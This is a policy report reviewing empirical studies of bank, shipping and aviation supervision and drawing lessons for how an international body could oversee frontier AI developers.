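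After the handover, banks under the ECB reduced lending to riskier companies compared with banks under national supervisors. The reduction was about 8% in the crisis countries and 5% elsewhere for a company whose share of overdue debt was one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) higher. The estimated difference between a company with no overdue debt and one with only overdue debt was 43% in the crisis countries and 36% elsewhere.

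Those estimates compare companies in the same industry. When the researchers compared loans to the same company, as Haselmann and colleagues had done, the reduction was smaller but still significant in the crisis countries, and it disappeared elsewhere.

Germany was among the countries where the effect disappeared, which seems to contradict the German result, but the two studies measured risk differently. Haselmann and colleagues looked at companies that banks considered likely to default, while Altavilla and colleagues looked at companies that had already fallen behind. A bank can reduce its risk weights by avoiding the first group. Lending to the second group often means giving a failing company more credit so that it can keep paying interest and the bank can avoid admitting a loss. That was probably more common in countries that had just been through a debt crisis.

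Altavilla and colleagues estimate that, in the crisis countries, banks supervised by the ECB lent 11% more than other banks to companies with no overdue debt. Estimates for the other countries ranged from 6% (not statistically significant) to 15% (significant). The ECB's banks also did not reduce lending to more productive industries. If these figures are right, central supervision changed which companies received loans more than it discouraged lending.

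The effect was strongest in countries with weak public institutions, as measured by World Bank indicators such as corruption and the rule of law. A country's level of financial distress made little difference. The effect was also stronger for banks with assets of hundreds of billions of euros, but not for the largest bank in each country.

Altavilla and colleagues therefore doubt that local capture was the main problem, because a small country's biggest bank should have been well placed to influence its supervisor. They suggest that national supervisors paid too little attention to the harm a huge bank's failure could do abroad. That would fit the theory in which a national supervisor ignores foreign lenders' losses, but the pattern could also arise if influence depended on a bank's absolute size.

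*Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of this research and again concludes that central supervision tends to reduce risk-taking. It adds two explanations: the skill and resources of national supervisors, and the number of local jobs in the borrowers' industries. The second suggests that some national authorities were protecting their economies. Haselmann and colleagues looked for such protection in Germany and did not find it, so national supervisors may have been lenient for different reasons in different countries.

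### Where the risky loans went

The most important disagreement is over whether banks under national supervisors took on the loans that the ECB's banks gave up. Haselmann and colleagues found that they did. Altavilla and colleagues added up each company's loans from all its banks and found that risky companies that relied more on ECB-supervised banks ended up with less credit in total, so other banks had not made up the difference. In some estimates, the other banks seemed to reduce their lending as well.

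Both findings could be correct. A risky German company that loses a loan from a large bank can try one of many savings or cooperative banks, whereas a company in a country with a few dominant banks has fewer alternatives. The German register used by Altavilla and colleagues also includes only loans of €1 million or more, and they report results for groups of countries, so the average could hide a shift within Germany. Neither study follows risky loans that moved to investment funds or other non-bank lenders.

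*The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026) examines the annual accounts of about 3,800 banks in 18 countries from 2010 to 2021. Among banks under national supervisors, lending grew faster in countries where the ECB supervised more of the rest of the banking system. Where the ECB's share of a country's banking assets was 10 percentage points higher, these banks' loans grew by about 1.1 percentage points more a year. The average bank's loans grew by 6.3% a year.

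Baum and colleagues interpret this as a benefit, because safer large banks may have made the whole system more stable. But it could equally be the shift that worried Haselmann and colleagues. The growth was faster in countries with many competing banks, as one would expect if small banks were taking business from large ones.

Two findings make the less worrying interpretation more plausible. Banks under national supervisors did not report significantly more bad loans where the ECB's share was higher, and their lending grew more slowly in countries where the ECB's banks had reduced their bad loans the most. If small banks had mainly been lending to borrowers other banks had rejected, the opposite would have been more likely. But the evidence is inconclusive, because bad loans can take years to appear and the accounts do not identify individual borrowers.

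### Steadier lending

Baum and colleagues mainly studied whether lending became steadier. For each bank, they measured how far loan growth each year departed from the bank's own average and from growth at other banks in the same country. These departures were about 17% smaller when the ECB supervised a bank. The bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was also about 1.5 percentage points higher, though this result was only weakly significant. Loan growth was 2.7 percentage points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

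Steady lending helps companies that need to renew their loans, but it does not necessarily mean that banks are taking less risk. A bank could make the same number of bad loans every year and still appear steady.

Volatility fell more in countries where national supervisors had previously had less training or fewer postgraduate qualifications. This supports the revised explanation from Altavilla and colleagues, but the differences were only weakly significant, and data on supervisors were missing for several countries, including Germany and France.

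The researchers also examined what happened to the wider economy when large banks suddenly cut lending. Before 2015, an unexpected 1% cut in a country's lending, weighting banks by size, was associated with economic growth about 0.26 percentage points lower the following year. From 2015 onwards, the difference in growth was close to zero. This is weak evidence about supervision because it compares two periods rather than two groups of banks, and the later period was also calmer for other reasons, including the end of the debt crisis.

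Baum and colleagues describe their comparison of banks as descriptive, not causal. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?* (Avignone, Altunbas and colleagues, 2021) used difference-in-differences on 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and also found that banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national supervisors.

### Before the handover

Banks knew well in advance that they would be moving to ECB supervision. The European Commission proposed the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) in September 2012, and governments had agreed on the main size thresholds by the end of that year. Before the ECB took over, it worked with national authorities on a comprehensive assessment of the banks, which examined more than 800 loan portfolios and reduced the stated value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion.

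Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, used accounts from 2011 to 2014 to compare 103 banks that expected to move to the single supervisor with 233 that did not. The first group reduced lending more than the second before the handover. Their capital ratios rose, although they had not raised more capital.

A bank with €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a capital ratio of 8%. If it reduces its assets to €94 billion, the ratio rises to 8.5%, even though its owners have put in no new money. The bank is somewhat safer, but part of the burden has fallen on companies looking for loans.

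Fiordelisi and colleagues conclude that the banks expected the ECB to be tougher than national supervisors. The banks may instead have been preparing for the comprehensive assessment, since failing it would have been embarrassing and expensive whoever supervised them afterwards. These two explanations are hard to separate because the assessment and the move to ECB supervision affected the same banks at nearly the same time.

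Altavilla and colleagues found a different timing for risky loans. Banks in the crisis countries began to avoid companies with overdue debts only in the second half of 2014, when the ECB took over, rather than when they learned it would supervise them. The findings are compatible if banks first cut overall lending to improve their ratios, then became more selective once the ECB was inspecting them.

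Early reactions also complicate before-and-after comparisons, because the period before the handover is an unreliable baseline if a bank had already become more cautious in 2013. Haselmann and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the period between the announcement and the handover, and still found that risk weights rose significantly.

### Are small banks a fair comparison?

The most serious objection to this research is that the ECB took over banks because they were large, so anything else that affected large banks differently after 2014 could be mistaken for an effect of the new supervisor. For example, global regulators were introducing extra capital requirements for the most important banks at about the same time. In the German sample, the banks that moved to ECB supervision averaged €205 billion in assets, compared with €24 billion for those that stayed under national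 supervision.

One response is to compare banks close to the size threshold. Altavilla and colleagues compared the three smallest banks under the ECB with the three largest under the national supervisor in each country. The reduction in risky lending remained in the crisis countries but was not significant elsewhere. Haselmann and colleagues limited one test to banks with assets below €50 billion and still found higher risk weights under the ECB.

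Researchers have also looked for the same changes where the supervisor did not change, and have not found them:

- Haselmann and colleagues pretended that the threshold was €15 billion and compared banks on either side of it, all of which had stayed with the German authorities.
- Baum and colleagues repeated their analysis on large banks that had stayed with national supervisors.
- Fiordelisi and colleagues applied the ECB's size criteria to banks outside the euro area.
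- Altavilla and colleagues did the same in Romania and the Czech Republic, although only three banks in each country would have qualified.

These tests make it less likely that size alone explains the results, but they cannot rule it out, because no bank that stayed with a national supervisor was as large as the largest banks that moved to the single supervisor.

Haselmann and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing banks that had all moved to the single supervisor but had different supervisory teams. A bank with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area has more foreign supervisors on its supervisory team than a similar bank with subsidiaries outside it, for example in the United States. If distance from the home authority makes supervision stricter, the first bank should have higher risk weights. The table shows the result alongside their other estimates.

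| Banks compared | Extra increase in risk weights |
|---|---|
| German banks that moved and those that stayed, lending to the same company | 7.1 points |
| The same, without moved banks whose teams were mostly national | 8.4 points |
| Mid-sized German banks that moved, with more and fewer foreign supervisors | 2.2 points |
| Euro-area banks that moved, with mostly international and mostly national teams | 3.2 points |

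The last figure comes from whole balance sheets rather than individual loans, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. All four figures show an effect in the same direction, and for the euro-area banks the effect was no different in the countries hit by the debt crisis.

The comparison of mid-sized banks is less convincing than it looks. The share of local supervisors differed by only about 3% between the two groups, yet risk weights differed by 2.2 points. If the effect were proportional, replacing an entire local team with foreign supervisors would raise risk weights by more than 70 points, about ten times the main estimate. A few foreign supervisors on a team may have a disproportionate effect, but more likely, banks that expand within the euro area differ in other ways from those that expand elsewhere.

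Even with a perfect comparison group, it would be hard to isolate the effect of making the supervisor international, because the handover also brought new teams, closer inspections and a thorough review of the banks' loans. A national authority that had started afresh with the same resources might have achieved some of the same results. The evidence that the reform made supervision of large banks stricter is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so because the supervisor was international.

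### A European demand with national enforcement

Europe tried a weaker approach three years before the SSM. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that writes common rules for banks, told a group of large banks to raise their core capital to 9% of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012. National supervisors remained responsible for checking how the banks calculated their capital.

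In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Gropp, Mosk and colleagues compared these banks with others that did not have to meet the new requirement. The banks that had to meet it raised their reported ratios, partly by inflating the figures. Their owners' actual investment did not rise to match, and the banks did not become less risky.

They could do this because supervisors have some discretion over what banks subtract from their owners' money when they report capital. Banks have to subtract items that would be worth little in a crisis, such as the goodwill they record when they buy another company. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of its owners' money and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it subtracts €3 billion, it reports a capital ratio of 7%. If its supervisor lets it subtract only €1 billion, it reports 9% and meets the requirement, though it can absorb no more losses than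 before.

Banks inflated their capital more in countries where lending was likely to shrink, which suggests that national authorities allowed it to protect their local economies. The short deadline and the debt crisis probably made authorities more lenient than usual, so they might enforce a common standard more strictly in calmer times.

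## American banks under changing supervisors

The European banks that moved to a new supervisor did so once and were selected largely by size. In the United States, thousands of small banks change supervisors every year or so while the rules stay the same.

An American bank needs a charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Riegle Act of 1994 spared these banks some paperwork by letting the two supervisors take turns examining them. Examinations are 12 months apart (18 for smaller banks).

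Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor rating raises the price a bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from merging or opening branches.

### A fixed rotation

It is usually hard to tell a strict supervisor from one with weak banks. If troubled banks chose state charters because they expected gentle treatment, state examiners might give worse ratings than federal ones even though they were more lenient. The rotation avoids this problem because state and federal supervisors alternate on a set schedule, whatever the bank's health.

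*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state ratings of the same banks, using 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Some banks got worse between examinations, but over 15 years this should have happened as often before a state examination as before a federal one. At the start, about 2,200 banks had a federal supervisor and 2,500 had a state one, and the two groups had nearly identical average ratings.

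| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state ratings, equivalent to marking about one bank in ten a full point lower. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) write that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. In the 2013 figures, the ratio is 1.6 overall, 2.7 for the Fed and 1.5 for the FDIC.

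Banks also reported slightly more seriously overdue loans under federal supervision, by about 0.04 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.16% of all loans. Their reported core capital was 0.07 points higher, compared with an average of 16.1% of risk-weighted assets, though this difference was only weakly significant. Lending grew at the same rate under both supervisors. Overdue loans were probably higher because federal examiners made banks report more of their bad loans, not because the banks made worse loans in federal years.

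These effects are small, perhaps because a bank that disliked a federal examiner's demands knew a state examiner would come next. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal visit.

### The cost of leniency

To test whether harsher federal ratings were deserved, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners later got into trouble. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" when the past gap between these ratings was one standard deviation wider, which would raise the average chance in a given quarter from 2.8% to about 3.9%. The estimate accounts for the bank's past ratings and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction.

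However, a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so tough federal examiners may have produced part of this result. Bank failures are a better test. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where the failure rate was one standard deviation higher. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, because a housing crash could both ruin banks and make state supervisors reluctant to act.

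When the rotation began, many banks went from having both supervisors at once to alternating between them. Over the next two years, their ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar banks and savings institutions whose supervision had not changed, and their reported overdue loans fell. Banks and examiners probably became less strict about recognising bad loans, since halving the number of federal examinations seems unlikely to have made the loans better.

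An international AI body with few staff might adopt a similar rotation, testing one model and accepting a national institute's report on the next. If the national institute were more lenient, a developer could submit its riskiest model when it was that institute's turn. Joint examinations would be slower but would not give the developer this choice.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations by looking at where and when the gap was widest.

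Concern for the local economy was the best-supported explanation. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and 20% wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. A supervisor worried about local jobs and lending would behave this way, and would be most lenient when banks most needed correcting. But the figures measure only the difference between the supervisors, so the gap may also have widened because federal examiners became harsher in bad times.

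Staff quality mattered somewhat less. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget made no clear difference.

The researchers also looked for a "revolving door", in which examiners treat banks leniently in the hope of being hired by them. They collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and counted how many had moved into finance. If the revolving door explained the gap, the states with the most such moves should have been the most lenient, but they were stricter. The researchers concluded that banks were hiring the more able examiners. Measures of corruption, such as convictions of officials, were unrelated to leniency. States with higher public spending per person, another possible warning sign, did have much more lenient supervisors, but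 it is hard to say why.

In an early draft, Agarwal and colleagues (2012) suggested that banks might have captured their state supervisors, because the gap was wider for large banks, which pay larger fees. In later versions, they found no support for self-interest as an explanation and noted that large banks also employ more people and are harder to examine. The gap hardly changed between drafts, so it is more certain than any explanation of it.

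A body whose staff are on loan needs to know why national examiners are lenient. If they lack training, the body can train them, but if they worry about the economy at home, they may bring that worry with them, especially if their next promotion depends on the authority that lent them. The obvious remedy is to keep examiners away from companies in their own country, as the European Central Bank does when it chooses the heads of its supervisory teams. This would be harder for AI, because so many frontier developers are American and qualified testers are scarce.

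### The states' objections

The main objection of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, to the first draft was that the examinations were not independent (CSBS 2012). State and federal examiners discuss their findings throughout the year and often visit a bank together. In a joint examination they agree on the rating, and the "lead agency" only manages the work. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, similarly told American Banker that the distinction comes down to who signs the report and whose letterhead is on it (Rehm, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*).

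This objection describes the work fairly but does little to weaken the result. Consulting each other should make the supervisors' ratings more alike, so the gap between them might be wider if they worked alone. The researchers also found the same pattern when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which have joint examinations.

Bill Haraf, California's banking commissioner, argued that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between visits. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told Rehm that this could not explain why the difference went in the same direction for 15 years. Seru has the better argument, because the rotation was designed without regard to banks' health.

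Haraf also suspected bias because two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve Banks. Seru said that outsiders needed colleagues with access to the confidential ratings, and that the Fed had not influenced the paper. State supervisors had their own interest in the argument, and Haraf feared that people who wanted to merge all bank supervision into one agency would use the findings.

CSBS had a stronger argument when it denied that the harsher rating must be correct. Ratings require judgement, and a state examiner may know that a local slump is temporary or may get a bank to fix its problems without a downgrade. The evidence on later distress weakens this objection, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero. A supervisor that prevented every failure would probably also prevent much useful lending.

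The letter's most important point for AI is about the largest banks, which the study did not cover. The average bank in the FDIC's rotation had only $95 million in assets in 1996. According to CSBS, federal supervisors never classed any of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in 2008 as a problem bank. CSBS cites November 2008 minutes in which Citigroup's liquidity was still rated 3, although the bank's federal supervisor was close to having to shut its national banks.

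Federal examiners could be strict with a small-town bank because its failure would barely affect the national economy. A failing Citigroup threatened the whole country, so federal officials were in much the same position as a state supervisor dealing with a struggling local employer. Frontier developers are more like Citigroup than a small-town bank. An American official on loan to an international body might find it easy to be strict with a small foreign company but very hard with OpenAI.

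### Banks that choose their supervisor

American banks can change supervisors by changing their charters, much as shipowners can choose which country's flag to fly. According to Agarwal and colleagues, research including the economist Richard Rosen's work from 2003 and 2005 suggests that banks look for softer supervisors by switching charters, merging or moving to another state.

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks received better ratings after they switched charters. A bank might switch when its business is already improving, which could also raise its rating, so Rezende used differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge. Lower fees give a bank a reason to switch even if its condition has not changed, which helps isolate the effect of switching.

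Ratings improved greatly whether banks switched to national or state charters, so neither system was simply more lenient. Supervisors seem to have rated newcomers generously. Banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests their new ratings were too good.

Banks also switch supervisors for other reasons. Since the financial crisis, most switches have been small banks moving from national to state charters. Law professor Arthur Wilmarth, quoted by the Richmond Fed, says these banks like having a supervisor nearby who answers the phone. Still, Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks appeared in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. Congress considered the risk serious enough to restrict switching by troubled banks in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions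 on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains how supervisors apply the restriction.

That law came after the failures of banks supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings institutions, or thrifts, which mainly make home loans. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a thrift, which put it under the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say that one of Countrywide's two previous supervisors had been examining its property appraisals more closely and that the other, the Fed, disliked a type of risky mortgage.

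The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. If JPMorgan Chase had not taken it over, the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund. A congressional investigation largely blamed delays caused by inconsistencies between OTS and FDIC oversight. CSBS disputes that supervision was shared. It says the OTS was in sole charge for most of the thrift's life and the FDIC had only backup powers, which the FDIC board's own policy severely restricted. On this account, the FDIC might have helped if it had been able to act.

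These two cases do not establish that the OTS was lenient with ordinary thrifts. When Agarwal and colleagues compared all banks and thrifts, the OTS gave worse ratings than state supervisors did. When they compared the same institution under different supervisors, the OTS appeared to give better ratings, but the estimate was too imprecise to be of much use.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) merged into the supervisor of national banks in 2011, and many small banks reportedly switched to state charters afterwards. Similarly, an international AI body would stop developers from choosing among its members' supervisors, but they could still move to a country that had not joined. Even within the body, a country hoping to attract a developer might supply examiners who would treat the company leniently. The body, not the host country, should therefore choose each company's examiners.

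### Two supervisors for 500 thrifts

The studies of rotation and switching compare different supervisors. An office move in 1983 makes it possible to study a single supervisor that lost nearly all its staff. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised thrifts at the time. The one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas that September, mainly because Dallas had a better airport.

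Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that the staff received little help with moving and that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 thrifts. In later years, three thrifts per supervisor was considered normal. The shortage lasted about two years.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the region's federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules. The unsupervised thrifts put more money into commercial property, construction and similar ventures. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in these risky investments had grown by about 7 percentage points more than at other thrifts. Thrifts then had capital worth only about 3.5% of their assets, so losing half of the extra investments would have wiped out the average thrift's capital.

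The thrifts also grew 15 to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they used more accounting devices such as goodwill. Excluding these, their ratios fell by about one percentage point.

The Texas property boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because risky investments also rose faster in Arkansas than in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Similar commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not take more risk. Some other local cause is possible, since all the affected thrifts were in one region, but it would have had to affect thrifts but not commercial banks.

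In a rough calculation, Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the shortage caused about 24 more thrift failures and cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failed thrifts in the region were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing, which suggests that supervisors were slow to close them.

The rules and the supervisor's legal powers had not changed, so this episode isolates the effect of staffing. The rotation study found no link between leniency and the number of examiners per bank, but it compared states with ordinary differences in staffing, whereas the Dallas office had almost no supervisors left. More attention may help even where supervision already works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) found that banks receiving more supervisory attention held safer loans than similar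 banks and grew no more slowly.

In early 1986, the other eleven districts ended the crisis in Dallas by lending it 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, and the visitors' findings led to over 500 criminal referrals. Risky investments at the district's thrifts no longer grew faster than those at thrifts elsewhere, although the visitors had known almost nothing about these thrifts when they arrived.

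This suggests that outsiders can be effective quickly if they inspect a company in person, which is encouraging for a body that relies on staff on loan. Outsiders who work from a distance may be less effective. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used public data to predict banks' ratings and found that examiners based farther from a bank gave ratings closer to the predictions. Those examiners probably had less private information about the bank. An AI body working from abroad could similarly end up repeating what developers publish about their own models.

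The Dallas visitors also came from the same federal system, and their home districts had little to gain by protecting Texas thrifts. National governments that lent staff to an AI body could recall them during a dispute over a particular model, leaving the body as short-staffed as the Dallas office had been. The body would need enough permanent examiners to keep working without the lent staff.

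## Firms that escape oversight: shipping and aviation

Shipowners have far more choice of regulator than American banks, which still have an American supervisor after switching charters. Under international law, the country whose flag a ship flies is responsible for the ship's safety, and some countries register ships that have no other connection with them. Seafarers' unions call these registers flags of convenience. The three largest registers (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) account for more than a third of the world's shipping capacity. Registers earn fees from owners, so a strict one risks losing business to a lenient one.

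Changing flags to avoid inspection is an example of leakage, in which risky activity moves to firms, places or forms that a supervisor does not reach. The German loans that moved from large banks to smaller ones may be another example. Shipping and aviation have had decades to deal with leakage, and their solutions are similar. In both, an international body sets the standard, and the countries that ships and airlines need to visit enforce it.

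### Inspecting ships in port

The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, writes safety and pollution rules for ships but cannot inspect or detain one. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled its entire cargo of oil. Four years later, European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which their port officials check foreign ships against the international rules, a practice called port-state control. Owners can change a ship's flag in days, but a ship delivering cargo to Rotterdam must still enter the port, where officials can inspect it.

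Officials choose which ships to inspect based on risk. A shared database scores each ship on its type, age, flag, operating company and past faults. Officials inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years. They first check the ship's certificates and walk around it, then look more closely if they find signs of trouble. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. If a ship's flag has a poor record and officials have detained the ship more than twice within two or three years, every port in the region can refuse it entry.

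Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) sorts flags into white, grey and black lists. The usual formula compares a flag's detentions over three years with a benchmark of 7% of inspections, and allows for chance variation. A flag with 200 inspections, for which the benchmark is 14 detentions, goes on the black list with 21 or more and on the white list with 7 or fewer. A bad record means more inspections for every ship in the register, so a register has a reason to turn away the worst ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands welcome foreign owners and have long been on the white list, so a register open to foreign owners is not necessarily lenient.

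Inspectors in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. They found faults in 60% of inspections and detained ships in 688 cases. Bans are much rarer. Paris MoU (2026) counted 19 in 2025, more than in the previous few years, but Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* (2019) gives 32 for 2017 and 24 for 2018.

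The detention rate rose from 3.15% in 2018 to 4.18% in 2025. This could mean that port-state control is failing, or that officials have become better at picking out dangerous ships and so detain more of those they inspect. Falling rates are equally hard to interpret. In Asia and the Pacific, where a similar agreement applies, inspectors made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 and the detention rate fell, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats Tokyo MOU's claim that a falling accident rate, closely correlated with the detention rate, proves its success. But newer ships could have lowered both rates even if inspections had no effect.

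*Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) provides better evidence, combining 183,819 inspections with six years of accident records. It found a measurable effect of inspections on very serious accidents, but not on less serious ones. Inspections may be most effective at preventing very serious accidents, or records of less serious ones may be too incomplete to show an effect. Estimates like these could also understate the benefit, because inspectors choose ships that are more likely to have accidents.

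Port inspectors still miss many dangerous ships. More than 70% of ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port-state inspection that year, according to research reported by TradeWinds. This would be weaker evidence of poor targeting if most safe ships had not been inspected either. But the researchers estimated that a model using data on past accidents, rather than mainly past detentions, could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

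Ports also differ in how strict they are. *The Global View on Port State Control* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) found that differences in the chance of detention mainly reflected the port country and how it treated faults, and not necessarily the ship's age, size, flag or owner. Owners can therefore look for a lenient port as well as a lenient flag, provided they have cargo to deliver there. For example, many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of sanctions sail past European coasts under obscure or false flags and unload in countries with looser checks.

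### Auditing aviation authorities

An airline's home country licenses it, and other countries normally accept the licence. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets the minimum standards. Since 1999 it has audited national authorities to check whether they have adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines fix faults. It publishes a score for each country and can issue a public warning called a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground an aircraft.

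The United States adds a penalty by limiting access to its market. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. Two years later the FAA began rating foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards. If an authority fails, the country's airlines can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The restrictions apply to all of the country's airlines, which gives careful ones a reason to press their government for better supervision.

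The European Union can ban a single airline or every airline that a country supervises. In January 2004 an Egyptian charter flight crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but the passengers had no easy way of knowing. The EU has published a common list of banned airlines since 2006, so a danger that one member state discovers now leads to a ban in every member state.

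These penalties can change how an authority works. ICAO issued a warning about Thailand in June 2015. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018.

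It is harder to show that such reforms prevent crashes. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights. They would average two fatal accidents per decade, but would have about a 14% chance of having none. Even a decade without a fatal accident after a reform would therefore be weak evidence that the reform had worked. Comparing countries gives more data, but countries with weak authorities are often poor and may also have worse airports and older aircraft.

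Audits of the aviation authority in an airline's home country can also miss faults that originate in other countries. The EU cleared Indonesia's Lion Air in 2016, and two years later one of the airline's Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, largely because of software that American officials had approved.

### Developers that stay outside

Moving a frontier developer to a new country would be much harder than changing a ship's flag, because the developer needs specialised staff and enormous data centres. Customers can move more easily, so if an international body slowed its members' developers, some customers would turn to companies in non-member countries.

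A market-access condition would address this in the same way as port-state control. Demis Hassabis proposes an American standards body that would eventually impose one. TechCentral reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models from any country would have to pass the tests before being deployed in the United States. The plan does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part, and a company that earned its money in China could ignore the tests, just as a ship that never visits Europe can avoid inspection there.

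Hassabis would exempt start-ups, which could also let some frontier developers escape oversight. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up, and its Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The exemption would need to depend on what a company's models can do rather than on its age or size.

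Computing thresholds have a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. The table compares models' scores on this index with estimates of the computing power used to train them.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 |
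| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 |

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. Kimi K2.5 seems to have come close to GPT-5's score with about a tenth of the training compute, though the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first need to find out how capable the model is.

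Developers could also stay below a threshold by dividing work among related companies. The US government addressed a similar tactic in its November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, applies to subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies and covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. An AI body could use the same methods to count training runs.

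### Models used before release

A market-access condition does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the company is not selling it. The body could require records of internal use if the company later applies to sell the model, much as port inspectors can read a ship's logbook. This might deter some carelessness, but any harm from internal use would already have happened.

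Controls on chips could take effect earlier, before a model is trained. Belfield suggests that governments could allow only developers that accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training. Inspectors could then set conditions on how a company used the finished model internally. However, the country with the data centres would have to enforce this, and for most frontier developers that is the United States. Monitoring that shows only whether chips are in use would also not reveal whether a model was fixing the company's own software or breaking into someone else's.

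Keeping a model inside the company also gives thieves more time to steal it. Belfield noted in 2024 that no developer had security that would probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Unless security has improved a great deal since then, a body that ordered a long delay would also need to check how well the company protected the model.

### How far behind the others are

The benefit of making a supervised developer wait depends partly on how soon an unsupervised one can offer the same capability. Most estimates of this delay compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the estimates also give a rough idea of how far Chinese developers are behind, although some Chinese models are closed.

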